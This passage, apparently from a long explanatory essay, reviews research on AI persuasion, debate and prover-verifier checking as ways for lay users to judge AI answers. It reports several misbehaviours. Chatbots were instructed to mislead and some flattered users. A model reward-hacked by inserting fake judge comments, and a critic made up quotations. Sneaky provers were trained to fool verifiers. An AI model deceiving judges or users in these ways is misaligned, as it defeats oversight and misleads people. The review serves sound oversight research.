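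| Fifth question | Feedback, adviser always right before | Feedback, adviser always wrong before | No feedback, always right before | No feedback, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (Experiments 1 and 2) | 95 | 61 | 90 | 89 |
| One the participant had confidently answered correctly (Experiment 3) | 67 | 21 | 38 | 48 |
| The same, but with a one-line hint instead of a conversation (Experiment 3) | 25 | 6 | 19 | 16 |

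With feedback, people learned to follow the good adviser more than the bad one. Without it, they followed both about equally, and the difference (38 versus 48 per cent) could be chance. An adviser that had been right half the time also did as well as the others without feedback, at 88 per cent in the second experiment.

In Experiment 3, the adviser argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question regardless of its earlier record. After giving four correct answers in a row, it talked 67 per cent of people out of a correct answer, even though their average confidence in that answer was 95 per cent. Users can learn from a track record how often an adviser is right, but they can't use it to tell which particular answer is wrong.

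Feedback did not fully protect people from the bad adviser either. In the first experiment, participants who had just seen it fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 per cent still took its word on a question they were unsure about. They thought honest error and an instruction to mislead were about equally likely explanations for its failures, though the researchers had instructed it to mislead.

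People relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. Users outside the laboratory seldom get such prompt feedback.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were recruited online like the people they advised, and gave everyone feedback. Across all five questions, people ended up with the model's assigned answer 83 per cent of the time and with the human adviser's 65 per cent of the time. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 90 per cent of people after a perfect record and 55 per cent after a mixed one. The corresponding figures for human advisers were 51 and 45 per cent, so a perfect record barely helped them.

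The human advisers weren't experts, and about half the time they had to argue against the answer they had chosen. Even when defending a true answer, they made a false statement in 35 per cent of conversations, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The model did so in 5 per cent. The comparison therefore shows that a language model is more persuasive than an ordinary person who has been assigned a position, but not whether it would be more persuasive than a physicist.

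### When the truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort a comparison between true and false claims. Models persuaded 81 per cent of people when arguing for the true answer and 71 per cent when arguing for the false one, a likelihood ratio of 1.14. Someone who knew only that a chatbot had changed their mind would therefore have only slightly more reason to think its claim true.

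The advantage depended on how confident people were beforehand. The researchers estimated it at about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 per cent sure of their answer and 17 points for those who were 90 per cent sure. Confidence made people harder to persuade, but much less so when they were wrong. However, 45 per cent of the answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong, and people mostly consult an assistant when they are unsure, which is when the advantage was small.

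The advantage of true claims also appeared only in conversation. In the groups of the third experiment that got no feedback, the adviser persuaded 81 per cent of those who disagreed with it on the first four questions when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. Bare hints persuaded 25 per cent when right and 32 per cent when wrong. Discussion evidently gave people something to judge by, and some false answers are hard to defend under questioning. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54 per cent of conversations. A user can check the answer to this question by doubling once, whereas refuting a false claim about air resistance takes more knowledge.

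Participants who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting persuasion, although few claimed to be advanced. Participants who liked thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. The truth advantage for models may arise partly because they argue better for claims their training favours. That part of the advantage would disappear on subjects where the training is wrong.

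Advisers that flattered people also succeeded more often. After the researchers adjusted for other tactics and for how much the participant resisted, the odds of success were 1.8 times as high when the adviser used flattery, like the difference between success rates of 65 and 77 per cent. The odds were 2.5 times as high when the adviser's first message contained flattery. The advisers did not flatter people at random, so these results do not prove that flattery caused the success. A model can also persuade without flattery. GPT-5 flattered people in 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still highly persuasive.

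Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, which may have made them more willing to give in. The researchers also measured their beliefs only immediately after each conversation. The high success rates may therefore not be typical of everyday use.

### More facts and less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied persuasion on 707 British political issues, with 19 models and 76,977 participants. Unlike conspiracy theories or answers to physics puzzles, policy preferences are not true or false, so the study cannot measure a truth advantage in the usual sense. It can show how making a model more persuasive affects the accuracy of its claims.

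The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. Some described established techniques, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction, which simply told the model to provide facts and evidence, shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people have worried about, added less than 1 point.

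When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. It also made more claims, over 25 per conversation instead of fewer than 10. That is roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two.

Training had a similar effect. The researchers built a reward model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion, and had the chatbot send the highest-scoring one. In open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The researchers did not intend to reward inaccuracy, just as OpenAI did not intend to reward flattery when it added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training.

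When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods may not be what persuades people. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims quickly. A developer could therefore remove false claims without making a model much less persuasive. Similarly, when Costello and colleagues restricted GPT-4o to accurate claims, it argued against conspiracy theories almost as well as before.

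The study's participants were paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Perhaps few people would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot for that long, but users who want help with their own problems already have long conversations with assistants, as Brooks did.

### Should an assistant try to persuade?

The case for persuasion starts with the harm false beliefs do. Someone who wrongly thinks a treatment is poison may refuse it, and Brooks spent three weeks on worthless mathematics because nothing in the conversation talked him out of it. People generally want their beliefs to be true, so an assistant that withholds good evidence isn't clearly respecting them. The 2024 study found that evidence can shift even firmly held beliefs.

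Jones and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between arguing for an answer and merely announcing it. Suppose an assistant is right in 90 of 100 disagreements. At the rates from the first four questions of the third experiment, a conversation would correct about 73 people and mislead about 5, while a bare hint would correct about 22 and mislead 3. On these figures, the number corrected minus the number misled is higher for conversation as long as the assistant is right in more than about 22 per cent of disagreements. Plain disagreement, with stated grounds and confidence, falls somewhere between a hint and a conversation, and none of these experiments tested it.

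The main argument against persuasion is that the same method works for falsehoods. An assistant that is wrong in all 100 disagreements would mislead 48 people by conversation and 32 by hints, and those people could not tell that they were talking to the bad assistant. Defenders of persuasion can reply that developers should let the assistant argue only for conclusions it has good reason to accept, using only accurate claims. The third conspiracy study showed that this rule would be a real safeguard. But users have to trust that the rule is in force, and a business or government that controls the assistant's instructions may have reasons to change it.

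Scale makes this worse, because a doctor with a mistaken belief misleads some of their own patients, who may later meet a doctor who disagrees, while an assistant can pass the same belief on to millions of people. When those people compare notes, their agreement will look like independent confirmation, although by Goldman's reasoning it adds almost no evidence. The usual reply is that scale multiplies corrections as well as errors, and that an assistant which never argues leaves persuasion to less scrupulous sources. This reply is convincing where the evidence is strong and the developer can measure how often the assistant is right. It is much weaker for political opinions, which can't be checked against a set of correct answers, and where a small push in one direction, repeated across a country, could change the result of an election. OpenAI's written rules restrict such steering.

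Others would prepare the user rather than restrain the assistant. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings that language models can sound confident while presenting one side of an issue. One version also told people that the AI had been instructed to make them agree or disagree with a particular statement. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who found that people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when it gave them misinformation. They also found that offering a way to verify its answers could make people more sceptical. But unless a general warning helps people tell good advice from bad, it will also make them doubt an assistant that is right.

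### The line between persuasion and manipulation

The conspiracy studies show that even an accurate assistant can bypass people's judgement, because it can mislead them with true statements. A well-intentioned assistant can also bypass their judgement, for example by flattering someone into accepting the right answer to the Monty Hall problem without giving them a reason to accept it.

One useful test is whether the argument would still persuade the user if they knew how the assistant had chosen it. An explanation of why the host in the Monty Hall problem has to open a particular door passes, because it works just as well on someone who knows that the assistant wants to convince them. Praise fails, because it stops working once the user learns that it was meant to make them agree. Five supporting facts fail if the assistant picked them out of 20, unless it also reports what the other 15 show.

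The test is less decisive when an assistant produces many relevant facts. Nobody can weigh each of more than 25 claims in one conversation, and users are probably persuaded partly by the sheer number. An assistant could instead give the two or three facts its confidence mainly depends on, along with the best evidence against its view. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that this would persuade fewer people, but users would have a better chance of judging each fact on its merits.

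## Debates between AI models before lay judges

If a chatbot misleads people with selected facts, one remedy is to reward a second model for pointing out the facts the chatbot left out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way when people cannot check their answers. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Only the winner is rewarded, so each copy does better by exposing the other's errors. After training, the model can answer without a debate, because it should have learned to give answers it could defend in one.

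The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best way to win a debate. Irving and colleagues present the assumption as a claim to test, and it may hold for some subjects and judges but not for others.

### How an opponent can expose a flaw

Suppose a borrower asks which of two £20,000 loans costs less in total, one at 6 per cent over ten years or one at 5 per cent over twenty. The first debater recommends the twenty-year loan because it has the lower rate and a monthly payment of £132 instead of £222. Both facts are true and could easily persuade someone who doesn't know how interest builds up. The second debater tells the borrower to multiply each payment by the number of months, which gives £26,640 for the ten-year loan and £31,680 for the twenty-year loan. The borrower can do this without knowing how to calculate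 a loan payment. The first debater could then dispute only the payment amounts, which the borrower could check against the lender's written offer.

An opponent can also narrow a dispute that is too large for the judge to examine. If two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 receipts, one gives a subtotal for each half and the other says which subtotal is wrong. They split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single receipt, which the judge can read. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers.

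"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate to a result in the theory of computation. It considers a judge who can do only short calculations. In a two-step debate, the first debater can win if some statement would convince the judge no matter how the opponent replies. With more steps and perfect debaters, this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent, the judge can settle only problems in NP, whose answers come with evidence that is quick to check. Most researchers believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

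Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may reject a good rebuttal because it contradicts what they already believe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses another difficulty, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater offers a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The opponent can tell that the conclusion is false but can only guess which step is wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) adds that a debater may sincerely believe the false answer it defends. Such a debater may defend its answer just as well as its opponent defends the true one.

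### Experiments with a hidden text

In the first tests with people, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave readers one human-written argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer about a long passage they had not read in full. The arguments did not make the readers more accurate (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022), and neither did adding a round of counter-arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

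In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited debaters, mostly from a university debating team, to argue about science-fiction stories that the judge could not see. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge chose when to end the debate. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert defends one answer and the judge can ask questions. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies.

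In half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent would have had a strong incentive to quote that evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and defending wrong answers.

Newer models did better. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges answered questions about similar stories correctly 60 per cent of the time unaided, 78 per cent with an AI consultant and 88 per cent with two AI debaters. The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. With AI judges, this raised accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies,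 where the model had no opponent to challenge it.

These judges lacked information that a genuine quotation could supply, whereas lay users often lack skill. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weaker AI models as judges on tasks that included mathematics and science questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions a 2024 study in which people with no coding experience judged AI debates about code, with mostly negative results.

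### 507 judges and ten unfamiliar topics

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran the largest of these tests on questions that laypeople might ask. They recruited 507 people online and chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and "mirror" molecules. They withheld no information from the judges, whose only disadvantage was their own lack of knowledge.

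Each person first chose between two general statements, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers used this choice to give each group a roughly even mix of people with true and false initial beliefs. Each person then chose between two specific statements. In the supersonic example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market, and the other was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. People rated their confidence, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and also played the consultant.

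| | People | Right before | Right after | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

The rise in the debate group is statistically significant. But this group started ten points below the consultancy group, and well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. It started low because only about half of its members held the true general belief, compared with 60 per cent of the consultancy group, and people with the false belief tended to pick the matching false statement. The final scores, 57.6 and 48.75 per cent, differ by 9 points with a margin of error of about 15, so they alone do not show that debate is better.

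The last two columns account for the different starting points. Consultancy corrected people about as often as debate did, but it misled them four times as often. A consultant who defends a random answer moves people both towards and away from the truth, while debate mostly moved them towards it.

Two other groups also read a debate before going on to a discussion. One rose from 52 to 63 per cent after the debate and the other only from 50 to 54. The average gain across all three groups is about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate than the headline figure of 16.

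Some of the false statements may have been unusually easy to refute. The researchers required each debater to stick to the general belief behind its statement, so the debater defending the research story had to argue that working supersonic airliners did not exist. Its opponent only had to mention Concorde to refute this. Subject experts did not check the statements, and this supposedly false one is partly true, because the United States funded a supersonic airliner until Congress cancelled it in 1971.

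Debate did not fully overcome people's starting beliefs. Among those who started with the false general belief, debate raised accuracy from 20 to 44 per cent, which is still worse than guessing. People's confidence predicted their accuracy better after a debate than after a consultancy. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making people more accurate. After debates, people who were at least 75 per cent confident were right 74 per cent of the time.

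### Voting, discussion and related questions

Carro and colleagues got their highest accuracy by combining judges. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised the final figure to 65.3 per cent, a difference of only two groups, so it may not be a real improvement.

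Most of the benefit of voting follows from arithmetic. If three independent judges are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability 0.6, their majority vote is right with probability 0.648. If each judge is right less than half the time, the majority vote is less accurate than a single judge, so voting helps only if the debate leaves judges more likely to be right than wrong. Judges who discussed the question after the debate became more confident but no more accurate.

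Another 89 people answered one question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same topic. A debate can help with a different question only if readers learn facts from it, such as that Concorde existed, and not just which debater won. They were right 51 per cent of the time on the first question and 58 per cent on the second. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, because 58 per cent is close to the result for people who answered the debated question. The evidence is weak, because the score is not significantly better than guessing and the second question may have been easier.

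Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less. When they were not told to hold a particular belief, most of them answered most questions correctly before the debates. After the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, debate made its answers slightly less accurate. Developers therefore cannot assume that a debate format that helps people will also help an AI model standing in for them.

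### Contested claims about COVID-19

People may be harder to correct on subjects they care about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies. Initial accuracy was more similar between the two conditions than in Carro and colleagues' experiment, so the comparison is cleaner, but the sessions are not fully independent because each person judged several claims.

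Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both sceptics and people with mainstream views. Consultancy raised the sceptics' accuracy by 5 points but lowered the other group's by more than 7.

The researchers also separated the consultancies by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge, so we can estimate how a lone adviser affects a judge who disagrees with it. The table shows how often judges with mainstream views ended up right.

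| | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge began wrong, adviser disagreed | 77.5% | 43% |
| Judge began right, adviser disagreed | 39.5% | 87% |
| Judge began wrong, adviser agreed | 9% | 43% |

A debate has no single adviser to agree or disagree with, so its figures depend only on whether the judge started out right or wrong. The single adviser was much better than debate at correcting mistakes but much worse for people who started out right.

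### What this means for an ordinary chat

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person reviewing one model's answer is like a judge in a consultancy. The user can ask questions, but nobody else has a reason to bring up evidence the assistant left out.

There is an important difference, though. The consultants in these experiments defended a wrong answer about half the time, and a good assistant is wrong much less often. Suppose an assistant is right in a proportion a of its disagreements with users. On the figures above, the share of users who end up right is:

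- with the assistant alone, 0.775a + 0.395(1 − a)
- with a debate, 0.43a + 0.87(1 − a)

Debate and the assistant alone do equally well when a, the share of disagreements in which the assistant is right, is about 0.58. If the assistant is right in half of its disagreements, debate does better, by 65 per cent to about 59. If it is right in nine out of ten, the assistant alone does better, by 74 per cent to 47, because the opponent that protects people from bad advice also gives them reasons to ignore good advice.

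These figures come from small groups, with only 40 cases in which the consultant was right and the judge wrong. The wrong consultants were also following instructions rather than making honest mistakes. But Kenton and colleagues found the same trade-off in their 2024 experiments with AI judges. They let the consultant choose its own answer, which is closer to an ordinary chat. Judges followed it equally often whether it was right or wrong. When the consultant faced an opponent, judges followed right answers a little less often and wrong answers much less often.

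Debate has a clearer advantage when the user and the assistant share a mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, when a lone adviser agreed with a mistaken judge, the mistake went uncorrected in 73 of 90 cases, counting sceptics and people with mainstream views together. A user whose assistant agrees with them has little reason to look further. Allan Brooks was in this position until he checked ChatGPT's claims with Gemini.

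### Training with an opponent

Debate was originally meant for training AI models, and two 2026 studies tested parts of that plan with AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker model decide which answers deserve a reward. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed, and why. Neither had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

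Debate improved judges' verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. Neither condition held in the two pairs that did not benefit. The judges often summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. A strong model will usually know more than a lay user, so the main concern is that its objections will be of little use if the user can't or won't check them.

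Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went on to train a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether its answers were right. RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI model as the judge, and reward hacking means earning rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. When trained without an opponent, the model soon learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained such comments. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

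With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded the model directly for correct answers. The critic's main benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers need this stability most on tasks with no answer key, where they could not tell if accuracy had begun to fall.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words largely solved this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it only when the judge rejected a solution, so by late in training it rarely did so. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and reported errors that the solver had not made. Letting the solver reply partly made up for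 the weaker judge.

Neither study had lay human judges, and both used problems with definite answers. Critics trained this way could be worse for laypeople than the debaters Carro and colleagues used, which had no such training and worked under a strict word limit.

### Can one assistant argue both sides?

Few users would sit through a three-round debate before accepting an answer, so a shorter substitute would be useful. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first message provided nearly all of the debate's benefit. Adding a second consultant that argued independently for its own solution did not help, because the judge needed a check on the answer.

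The same model can argue both sides of a debate, as Claude did in Carro and colleagues' experiment and GPT-4o did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. A company could therefore have one copy of its assistant answer a question and another copy act as a critic, looking for mistakes. The two copies will share some errors, however, and the critic cannot point those out.

It is less certain that a single assistant can do the same by adding the best opposing case to its own answer. In the closest test with people, Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, participants accepted fewer wrong answers after two-sided arguments than after one-sided ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues describe another test from 2024, in which participants read AI-written debates between several characters on controversial issues. The debates changed their beliefs no more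 than ordinary search results did, though they gave some protection to those most prone to favour their own side.

Training against an opponent may also improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to beat each other with models trained separately as consultants. In one version, each side made a single statement without seeing the other's, so the two formats looked the same to the judge. The models trained in debate still led to more accurate judgments, perhaps because they had learned to avoid claims that an opponent could attack. An assistant that has never faced an opponent may write a weaker opposing case.

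The assistant may also write a weaker case for a position it disagrees with. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models argue more convincingly for positions they already favour. This does harm mainly when the assistant is wrong, because the user then gets a weak case for the correct position.

Presenting both sides also risks making a settled question look open. Someone who reads equally polished arguments about the Monty Hall problem may decide that experts disagree. The assistant could avoid this by saying which side it believes and how sure it is, then giving the most serious objection and a reply to it. That would keep some of a good adviser's power to correct people while showing them where the assistant might be wrong. None of these experiments tested that combination.

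A user can paste an answer into a new chat and ask whether it contains a serious mistake and, if so, how to confirm it. The question should allow for the reply that there is no mistake, because a critic that has to object will find something wrong with a correct answer too. Elasky and colleagues also let their critics agree with a solution.

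## Arguments built so that a weaker checker can test them

A user can check an answer more easily if it consists of steps they can test. Developers can train models to write answers like this, and users can ask for testable details during a conversation. Both approaches depend on checkability, which is how reliably a less capable checker can tell a correct argument from an incorrect one.

### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

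Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a large model at OpenAI to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model could check. They called the large model the prover and the small one the verifier. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power behind it. Training ran in rounds:

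1. The verifier studies correct and incorrect solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores. Every problem has a known answer, so a program can say which are which.
2. The prover solves a separate set of problems in one of two roles, picked at random. As the helpful prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. As the sneaky prover, it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
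3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, return both models to their starting state and begin again.

Each round trains the verifier on the tricks that fooled it in the previous round, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model usually isn't trained this way, which helps explain how training can gradually favour convincing errors.

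OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In the third, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, but the rest of its arithmetic was correct. Anyone with a calculator can catch the first-round mistake, but catching the third-round mistake requires rereading the problem.

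To see whether people benefited too, the researchers had 75 contractors judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. Solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer grew longer and eventually became unintelligible, and the contractors made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained model. With the helpful prover, the contractors' accuracy improved over the rounds until it matched their accuracy on the starting model's solutions, which were easy to follow but more often wrong.

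The helpful prover gave clearer answers, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

Like Wen and colleagues' evaluators, the contractors had little time but were not laypeople. Kirchner and colleagues also excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. Excluding them makes sense for comparing solutions, but they may have been the closest to lay users. The evidence that people found sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to catch is even weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

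The verifier's size also mattered. When it had one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced rambling nonsense. When it was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but explained them poorly. The researchers could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. Still, a developer who wants explanations for laypeople would need a verifier with roughly the same limitations as those readers, and nobody knows which model that is for medicine or law.

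### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another write it up. Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check, penalizing it for changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which had access to the correct answer, wrote convincing arguments for wrong ones.

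| Model | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's work after translation | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the older way | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the single prover is less reliable because Kim and Lee did not let that prover reason before it began its write-up, and they acknowledge that this may also have lowered its score.

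The theorem concerns an equilibrium in which the verifier chooses its strategy first, the translators respond optimally, and nobody gains by changing strategy. The game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every correct solution the translator writes and rejects every wrong solution, whoever wrote it. The proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available, so the theorem describes what ideal training would achieve. It does not show that a weak model, let alone a lay user, could act as the verifier.

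Kim and Lee noticed that the translated solutions generally became shorter and better organised, but they tested no people, so they did not measure whether readers judged the solutions more accurately. The translator also keeps the solver's mistakes, and 43 per cent of the solver's answers here were wrong, so the write-up helps a reader only if it makes those mistakes easier to see. The write-up may also differ from the way the solver found the answer. That matters little to a user who only wants to know whether the answer is right, because they can check the written steps.

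### How many checks are enough?

A user can also ask for details and check them one at a time. Zhang and colleagues work out when someone who does this has enough evidence to accept a claim. The user first decides how great a risk of accepting a false claim they will tolerate, written δ, and how many checks they have time for. They start with an evidence score of 1. If a check fails, they stop and do not accept the claim. If it passes, they multiply the score by 1 ÷ p, where:

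p = 1 − c(1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a properly done check, and c is the lowest chance that the user does the check properly. The user accepts the claim when the score reaches 1 ÷ δ, and does not accept it if they run out of checks first. Two guarantees follow:

P(user accepts, given that the claim is false) ≤ δ

P(user accepts, given that the claim is true) ≥ (a₁ × c₁) × (a₂ × c₂) × … × (a_K × c_K)

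In the guarantee for true claims, a is the lowest chance that the assistant supplies what the check needs, and K is the number of passes needed to reach the threshold. The user must have time for K passes.

The guarantee against accepting false claims holds even if the assistant is trying to deceive the user. When a claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1 ÷ p with a probability of at most p, and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the average score never rises above its starting value of 1. This means that a false claim has at most a 5 per cent (1 in 20) chance of ever reaching a score of 20, which limits the risk for a user who accepts a claim only if it reaches that score.

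Longer reviews protect better against false claims, but they also make a true claim more likely to fail, because the user may make a mistake or the assistant may produce the wrong record. Rejecting a claim under this rule therefore means only that the user lacks enough evidence to accept it.

### Checking a product without doing the multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of work. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a quick way to check the answer. Suppose an assistant says that A times B equals C. The user picks a random list of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by the list, and multiplies A by the result. They also multiply C by the original list. If the assistant is right, the two final lists always match.

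For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the assistant gives 51 instead of 50.

| Random list | A × (B × list) | Claimed product × list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Pass |
| 1, 0 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | Pass |
| 0, 1 | 22, 50 | 22, 51 | Fail |
| 1, 1 | 41, 93 | 41, 94 | Fail |

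A wrong product of any size passes the check for at most half of the possible lists. The lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the digit that multiplies a column containing a mistake. Changing that digit from 0 to 1 adds the column's errors to the comparison, so at most one list in each pair can pass. With five independent random lists, a wrong product passes every trial with probability at most (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. For grids with a thousand rows and columns, five trials take about 30 million additions and multiplications, compared with 2 billion for the full calculation.

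Suppose the user tolerates a 5 per cent risk, so the score has to reach 20. If they do every check properly, each pass doubles the score, and it reaches 32 after the fifth. If they do only 90 per cent of the checks properly, p rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Five passes then give a score of 19.9, so they need a sixth. Even with a perfect assistant, their chance of accepting a correct product is then only guaranteed to be at least 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent.

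The lists also have to be random, and the assistant must commit to its answer before it sees them. A user who always chose 1, 0 would never find the mistake in the example, and letting the assistant choose the lists would be no safer.

A lay user also may not know whether a proposed test is a real test. Allan Brooks had this problem with the code that ChatGPT gave him. The user needs some grounds for trusting the test that do not depend on the assistant's word, such as a textbook or a proof they can follow. For Freivalds' test, the pairing argument might be enough.

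Few everyday claims can be tested so efficiently. Zhang and colleagues also consider an organiser who checks a conference schedule against a list of 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If only one requirement is broken, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. If 90 per cent of checks are done properly, the organiser would need 332 random checks to pass to reduce the risk of missing the error to 5 per cent. Going through the whole list once would be quicker, though it would need a separate allowance for mistakes. The organiser can also check anything that looks suspicious, but passing those checks adds nothing to the score unless the organiser knows how often they would catch a false claim.

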